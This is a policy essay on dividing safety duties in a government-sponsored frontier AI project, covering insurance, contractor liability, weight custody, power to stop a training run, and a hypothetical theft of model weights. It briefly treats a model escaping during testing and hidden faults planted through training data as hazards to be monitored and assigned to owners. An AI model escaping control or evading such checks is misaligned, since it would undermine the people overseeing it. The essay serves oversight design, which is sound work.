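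Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government already makes insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for AI. This would help insurers estimate the size of a loss, but much less its likelihood, and it would miss disasters that nobody had imagined. Trout found that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, but that they did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long pandemic lockdowns. Governments did not foresee them either, so the insurers' failure is a weak argument for leaving the risk to officials instead.

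Even a roughly estimated insurance premium would make a developer pay now for a risk it would otherwise ignore. An insurer could also refuse to cover a firm that lacks basic protections, as some cyber insurers do with customers that rely on passwords alone.

### Will insured firms take less care?

In Shavell's model, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can check the firm's precautions. Suppose the law makes a developer insure against the whole $10 billion accident. If the insurer can check the $20 million precaution, taking it lowers the fair premium by $50 million, so even a poor firm will take the precaution. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays the same and the firm saves money by doing nothing. Compulsory insurance would then make matters worse than leaving the firm uninsured, because the threat of bankruptcy at least puts the firm's own assets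 at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that the effect depends on what insurers can observe.

Some AI precautions are easy to check, such as whether two people must approve a transfer of model weights. The quality of a laboratory's safety training is much harder to judge, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. An insurer would need the access that METR had, plus security clearances for a model on a classified network. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests. The scores would help insurers set premiums without revealing the tests, but an insurer could not tell from a score which fault to fix.

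### Harms beyond any fund

By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, including those from hurricanes. A scheme with a $15 billion limit would pay 15 cents on the dollar after a $100 billion accident unless Congress added money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also foresees disputes over what counts as an AI incident. If a model helps someone attack a hospital network, the fund's managers could call the attack an ordinary crime. Price-Anderson does not cover claims arising from an act of war, and an AI fund with the same exclusion might refuse to pay for a military system's worst failures.

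Compensation also cannot undo some losses. It can pay to rebuild a power station, but it cannot bring back the dead or recover every copy of a stolen model. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no court to order payment and nobody to receive it. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover such a risk, and suggests that the government charge developers a premium for it and spend the money on safety. The premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous work. It could discourage developers from building riskier models, but only if the government could tell which models were riskier.

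## How a state-sponsored frontier AI project could divide these duties

These insurance schemes all assume a private developer. In a state-sponsored project, the government would commission the dangerous work, so it could settle most of the duties in the contracts before training started. No American project of that kind is publicly known, but one programme can be compared with the project to build the atomic bomb.

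### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission joins government supercomputers, data and laboratories to AI models and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the Department's Under Secretary for Science, runs it. The mission produced 297 projects in its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026).

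The Genesis Mission mostly uses frontier models that companies have already trained. Its AI agents run on leading models from American industry, with versions tuned for the Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency, according to the department's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the partners.

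The companies give the government much of the support. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that firms had committed AI tools and computing credits to the Mission's consortium. Anthropic was one of them, although a court had just allowed the Defense Department to keep the company out of the department's systems. Donated credits weaken the government's usual leverage over a supplier, because an agency cannot withhold payment for something it gets free.

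Researchers reach the models through a shared gateway, where they pick a model and generate a key. A demonstration video that FedScoop described in July 2026 advertised "No waiting on procurement." This is convenient, but a laboratory that never negotiates with a supplier depends entirely on whatever safety terms the Department obtained for everyone.

The closest thing to a state-commissioned model is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August with Arcee, a company that had already built a 400-billion-parameter model. The Department also invited other organisations to supply base models, training data and fine-tuning for the wider family of Genesis models, so several firms and universities may contribute to a single model. It describes Genesis-Science-1 as a tool for tasks such as modernising old scientific code and running simulations, not as a rival to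 the most capable general-purpose models.

Anyone will be able to download the model's weights, so no one will need to keep them secret. Institutions that run the model must design and enforce their own controls, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. People will approve safety and security decisions, but the Department has not said who they will be or which organisation will employ them. The published material also does not establish who is responsible for catching hidden faults that contributed data might introduce into the model.

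The order that created the Mission covers some of the duties in such a chain. The Secretary of Energy must set uniform cybersecurity standards for outside partners, vet everyone who seeks access, and write policies on who owns and may license the results. The order has no terms on liability, audit rights or subcontractors. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could also serve harmful ends, a problem it considers routine in fields such as biotechnology.

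Gil wants Congress to write the Mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). A statute could also fill the gap on liability. An executive order cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, so the Mission could not offer its partners a new nuclear-style indemnity on its own.

### How far the government directs private training

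Outside Genesis, the government has gained influence over who may use new models and when, but it does not direct their training. An order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

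Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the President to release it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the testing and that its deputy director would not say which companies take part.

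This influence could blur responsibility. If officials approve a company to use a new model and the company's staff misuse it, the laboratory will cite the approval. That would probably be a poor defence in court, because the government contractor defence protects a firm that followed precise government specifications, and a voluntary test before release does not specify how to build the model.

The administration has also considered owning part of the laboratories. Asked whether the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly suggested giving the government 5% of each leading AI company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Senator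 Bernie Sanders wants half, but in June no legal mechanism existed for such a plan (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Shares would give the government a claim on profits, but no right to read safety records or halt a training run unless the terms included those powers.

### What the proposals leave out

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multi-year contracts, and their equipment orders would get the highest priority under defence supply rules, but the recommendation does not divide any safety duties among them.

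Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a government project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He expected the laboratories and cloud companies to join it under something like a defence contract, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. His strongest arguments are that a start-up cannot keep foreign spies away from its model weights and that private executives should not control a decisive weapon. But a secure site for the researchers would not cover the many firms that build, power and maintain the computers, and Aschenbrenner does not work out who would be responsible for them.

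Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government would more likely extend its control step by step than take over the laboratories. So far, events in 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. Gradual control is harder on contractors in one respect, because no single contract sets out who is responsible for what.

Later writers have mostly debated whether to have a single project at all. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the laboratories would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice a Manhattan Project for AI and might sabotage it. A long chain of suppliers would give saboteurs more targets.

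The argument over ownership sharpened in 2026. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the AI companies without a bailout (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). Adam Thierer argues against both government control and government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy may well mislead as a guide to strategy, but the Manhattan Project is still one of the best-documented cases of a government dividing a dangerous technical job among private firms.

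### The Manhattan Project's contractors

The Army at first gave most of the engineering to one firm, Stone & Webster. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, judged the job too large for any one company. The Army then contracted separately with DuPont to produce plutonium, with Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman to enrich uranium by two different methods, and with the University of California to run the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Groves's office coordinated their work.

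DuPont did not want the work. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, and nobody could say how dangerous a plutonium plant would be. It accepted on unusual terms:

- the government paid all its costs, plus a fee of one dollar;
- the government covered its losses from the hazards of the work;
- DuPont kept no patents and could leave soon after the war.

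Groves recalled in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that government auditors asked for 33 cents of the fee back because the work had finished early.

A firm that can neither profit nor lose money on a project has little financial reason to be careful, but it also gains nothing by cutting corners. DuPont had its reputation to protect, and it controlled the engineering, subject to review by the Chicago scientists who had designed the process. It used that control to add a margin of safety, building the first large reactor with 2,004 fuel channels instead of the scientists' planned 1,500 or so. A contractor on a fixed price would have had to pay for the extra channels itself. In September 1944 the reactor started up and then shut down because one of its waste products was absorbing the neutrons it needed to keep running. The extra channels allowed the operators to add enough fuel to overcome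 this.

The indemnity also outlasted the people who signed it. Decades later, neighbours of the Hanford plant sued DuPont and others over the plant's emissions, and the government covered the cost.

Secrecy divided the work in another way. Groves wanted each person to know only what the job required. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the danger in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). Staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plants were storing enriched uranium dissolved in water. The people in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount start a deadly chain reaction. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, noticed the problem. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to say that it could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the danger worked. The Army relented, and the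 plant changed its storage.

An AI project could repeat this mistake. A cloud administrator who knows only that a directory is restricted cannot judge how much harm copying it could cause. A tester who never learns what a model did in earlier tests cannot plan for the next escape.

### Laboratories that the government owns and a contractor runs

Los Alamos became the model for the national laboratories. The Energy Department has 17, and contractors run 16 of them. The Department owns the land, buildings and equipment, and the contractor hires the staff. The Department reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee that depends partly on an annual evaluation. A federal office on or near the site supervises the contractor.

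For an AI project, the main attraction of a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is that the government can dismiss the operator and keep the laboratory. Los Alamos changed operators in 2006 and 2018, and most of its scientists stayed. In 2026, by contrast, the Defense Department could not drop Anthropic without also giving up Claude.

Operators pay little of the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson nuclear indemnity covers them, and under its standard contract the Department reimburses them for other claims by outsiders that insurance does not cover, unless their managers were guilty of wilful misconduct or bad faith. The Department relies on fees, fines and the threat of replacement, rather than liability, to encourage safety.

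A 2014 accident shows how that works across several firms. A subcontractor at Los Alamos packed nuclear waste with an organic cat litter that could react with it. A drum burst at an underground store that a different contractor operated in New Mexico, and the store closed for almost three years. The clean-up cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars. The Department cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for the year by about $57 million, roughly 90%, and later declined to extend its contract. The penalty was severe for the operator but only a fraction of the government's loss. The firms had also put the drum through all the checks that the storage site required, yet the fault still passed from one site to the other, even though the government owned both.

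### Three designs

No official plan contains the designs below. They are meant to test the rules and cases described so far, and the table's entries are suggested contract terms, not current law.

Under a **single prime**, one laboratory holds the only contract with the government and hires the other contractors, including the cloud host and testers. In a **government laboratory**, the state owns the site and the model, and an operating company runs them. Under a **programme office**, the government contracts directly with the laboratory, the host and the testing firm, and does the integrator's job itself.

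| | Single prime | Government laboratory | Programme office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability to outsiders | Laboratory pays up to a fixed sum, whichever firm was at fault; government pays above it | Government pays; operator faces fines and loses its fee | Each firm pays for its own faults; government pays for faults between firms |
| Audit rights | Government may inspect every tier | Site office sees the operator's records; an outside body inspects both | Office inspects each firm, and lower tiers through a required clause |
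| Clearance decisions | Government clears people; laboratory decides who needs access | Government clears people; site office approves access to weights | Government clears people; office approves access to weights |
| Custody of weights | Laboratory holds the decryption key, host holds an encrypted copy | Government owns both; operator looks after them | Office holds the key, host holds an encrypted copy |
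| Power to stop a run | Laboratory, or a government official directly | Laboratory director or site office | Office, and each firm for its own part |

A single prime contractor gives the government one firm to hold to account. But the laboratory would supervise the testing of its own model and would have a reason to play down its subcontractors' failures. Few firms could take the job, and Groves's experience with Stone & Webster suggests that even a capable one might have too much to do.

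A government laboratory is the safest place to keep the weights, because the project could store them on computers that no outside firm can access. But the laboratory would be slow and expensive to set up. Researchers can earn far more at private companies, and the clearance rules would exclude many of those willing to join.

With a programme office, the government would contract directly with each of the main firms, so privity would no longer be a problem for them. The agreements for the Defense Department's classified networks already look a little like this. The office would have to coordinate the firms, which the government failed to do with its two prime contractors at Y-12. Groves's office succeeded partly because he had the rank to overrule any contractor. A modern office would need staff who could argue with frontier researchers about their own model.

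The government can stop a run under every design in the table, and existing law partly provides for this. A standard clause lets a contracting officer order a contractor to stop work for up to 90 days, and the contractor can claim the extra cost. The Energy Department's safety rules also let a contractor's workers stop work when there is an imminent danger.

The cost of stopping a run matters more than the formal power to stop it. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a day's pause costs $4.8 million. Suppose a warning has a 2% chance of being real, and pausing to check would then prevent $1 billion of harm. The pause is worth $20 million on average. But a laboratory that expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm would save an average of $2 million by pausing, less than the $4.8 million cost, so it will carry on. Under the contract, the government should therefore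 reimburse the cost of any pause that someone calls in good faith, as it did for DuPont's extra fuel channels.

### A stolen model

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has trained a model for the project, and a cloud host holds a copy. An administrator with a security clearance, supplied to the host by a staffing firm, copies the weights to a server abroad. A year later, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital group, which loses $300 million.

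Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little more than two hours. The theft will succeed unless someone notices the traffic and cuts the connection before the copy finishes. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery helps the investigation but comes too late to stop the theft.

| | Single prime | Government laboratory | Programme office |
|---|---|---|---|
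| Who could see it in time | Host; laboratory, if it gets the host's alerts | Host; operator and site office, if they get the alerts | Host; office, if it has someone on duty |
| Who must report it | Host tells the government and the laboratory | Host tells the government and the operator | Host tells the office and the laboratory |
| Who can act that night | Host, or the laboratory by ordering it to | Host, operator or site office | Host, or the office by ordering it to |
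| Who pays the hospitals | Laboratory, then the government | Government | Host and staffing firm, as far as they can |

In each case the staffing firm must separately tell the government what it learns about its employee. The firm may learn nothing until the police call, because the logs belong to the host. Anything it did know, such as a sudden trip abroad, would have been most useful to whoever controlled the administrator's access before the theft happened.

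With a single prime contractor, the host's contract is with the laboratory, so a government official may have no right to give the host orders in an emergency. A clause must grant that right in advance. The host should also report the theft to the government too, because it may hesitate to admit it to the laboratory, its customer.

The programme office could give the order directly. The likely gap is in notifying the laboratory, which has no contract with the host and might not hear that its model has gone. Without a duty to tell the laboratory, the people who best understand what the model can do would learn too late to warn anyone. The staffing firm would still be a subcontractor of the host, so even in this flat design the government would have no contract with it.

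The government laboratory could avoid this particular theft by keeping the weights on its own machines. If it rented extra capacity from the host for a large run, it would face almost the same problem as a single prime contractor. A dishonest employee at the site could still take a copy, as Snowden and Martin did from the NSA's systems.

The designs would differ most in who pays. Suppose a court in the programme-office case finds the staffing firm 60% to blame for the hospitals' $300 million loss and the host 40%, and each owes only its own share. The staffing firm owes $180 million but has only $20 million. The host pays its $120 million, so the hospitals recover $140 million and are left $160 million short. Under the single prime, the laboratory would pay up to its fixed sum and the government would pay the rest, and the laboratory could then pursue the host. Under the government laboratory,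 the government would pay everything. The hospitals would recover the full amount under either of these two designs, as long as Congress had created an indemnity that covers stolen models. Without one, they would have to prove that somebody's negligence caused an attack a year after the theft, which is hard under any design.

Two cheap measures would have done more to protect the weights than any of these liability arrangements. If the host had capped outgoing traffic from the machines with the weights at 10 megabits per second, copying the weights would have taken more than nine days. Text answers need little bandwidth, so ordinary users might not have noticed the cap. If another organisation had held the decryption key and released it only to approved machines, nobody could have run the file the administrator stole.

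### One owner for each hazard

Each party in the invented theft could say that the traffic cap was someone else's job. One remedy is to name a person who owns each hazard, and to give that person the authority and the money to control it. For a frontier project, the list might begin like this:

| Hazard | Possible owner | Power the owner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A custody officer in the government | Set network limits and remove any person's access, at every tier |
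| Escape during a test | A test director | Inspect the environment and stop the test |
| Hidden fault from training | The laboratory's head of training | See all contributed data and delay delivery |
| Harmful use by the agency | An official outside the user's chain of command | Read the logs and suspend accounts |

The custody officer could have required the cap. If the host had objected that it slows maintenance, the officer would have needed a budget to pay for the delay. At Bagram, the Army refused to pay for the extra escorts that Fluor offered, which shows the risk of assigning a duty without the money to carry it out.

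A British accident is the closest test of this remedy. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently reviewed the aircraft's hazards for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, but the danger that destroyed the aircraft remained. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and had not made this clear to the Ministry. It also found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without examining it properly, and that the Ministry's project team had relied on both firms.

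Haddon-Cave called for clear personal responsibility and an independent regulator. Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Named individuals, called "duty holders", became personally responsible for the risk to life in the flying under their command, and they can restrict or stop that flying. The reform is a good answer to what went wrong, but it is hard to tell how many accidents it has prevented, because serious ones were already rare and British forces later left Afghanistan.

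The US Navy's reactor programme, which has a longer record, makes one director responsible for its reactors from design to disposal. The director supervises the contractors who build them and serves for eight years, long enough to see the results of their decisions. The Navy reports no reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine in the 1950s. But the programme also has generous funding and a technology that changes slowly, so it is impossible to tell from this record how much having a single person responsible contributed to safety.

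In the experiment with teams of AI agents, a safety lead helped most reliably when the team also had a written specification. This is some further evidence that a named owner is more useful when the contract describes what safe work looks like.

### Scapegoats

A named owner is convenient to blame. The *Nimrod Review* criticised ten people by name, including senior officers who had been carrying out cuts and who, Haddon-Cave thought, had let the savings distract from safety. Their defenders could reply that ministers had set the budget, and that naming officers spared the politicians much of the blame. A project that makes one person answer for everything may hide what the others contributed, which is the reverse of Thompson's problem of many hands.

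The danger is greatest when an owner cannot refuse responsibility for a hazard. If the custody officer asks for $2 million to install the traffic cap and a superior declines, responsibility for the hazard should pass to the superior in writing. The record would also help a court or inspector determine who made the decision. Owners who expect blame whatever they do will hide problems, so a project would have to protect people who promptly report their own mistakes.

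### A single point of failure

The owner might be ill, overworked or wrong, or might be the spy. A deputy can cover for illness but doesn't solve the other problems. As with interface failures, a different person should inspect the owner's work, and that person should come from outside the firm or office that employs the owner.

The number of people who must agree to stop a run affects both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose three officials each recognise 70% of real dangers and their mistakes are unrelated. The run would stop for 97.3% of real dangers if any one of them could stop it, but for only 34% if all three had to agree. Letting any one official stop the run would also cause more false alarms. If each official wrongly called a halt on 2% of days, the run would stop needlessly on about 6% of days, with each stop costing $4.8 million. A project could let anyone with responsibility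 for a hazard pause a run for a day and require several people to agree before it restarts.

### The government as customer, supervisor and insurer

All three designs give the government conflicting roles. As customer, it wants the model soon, but as supervisor it should delay a dangerous one, and as insurer it pays if its supervision was too lenient. Having to pay could make the government more careful, but the payment may fall due under a later administration and come from money that Congress provides separately.

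Anthropic's treatment in 2026 shows how the customer's needs can override the supervisor. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials had argued that it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without the Mythos model. Critical tests of the model's potential to break into foreign networks were also under way. If a product is banned because it is dangerous, its usefulness should not decide whether the ban applies. The NSA is also in an awkward position because it helps to test new models for safety and wants to use them.

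An ownership stake would give the government a fourth role. If a pause in training reduced a laboratory's value by $1 billion, a government with Altman's 5% stake would lose $50 million by ordering the pause, and one with Sanders's 50% stake would lose $500 million. These losses are small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, but officials would see them immediately and might never know what the pause had prevented.

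Congress has separated such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress moved regulation of commercial reactors to a new agency. The body that ran the weapons plants continued to oversee them. In 1988, after years of safety problems, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor the plants. The board is independent of the Energy Department and can inspect its sites, but it only makes recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer and can reject.

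A similar board for a frontier project would need members with clearances, access to every tier and enough technical staff to dispute the laboratory's tests. Advice that the Secretary can refuse might be enough for an ageing building, because Congress has time to notice the refusal. A training run can finish in months and a theft in hours, so an AI board would also need the power to order a short pause on its own. Someone outside the project office should handle accident claims, because an office that pays for its own accidents has a reason to find that the fund doesn't cover them.
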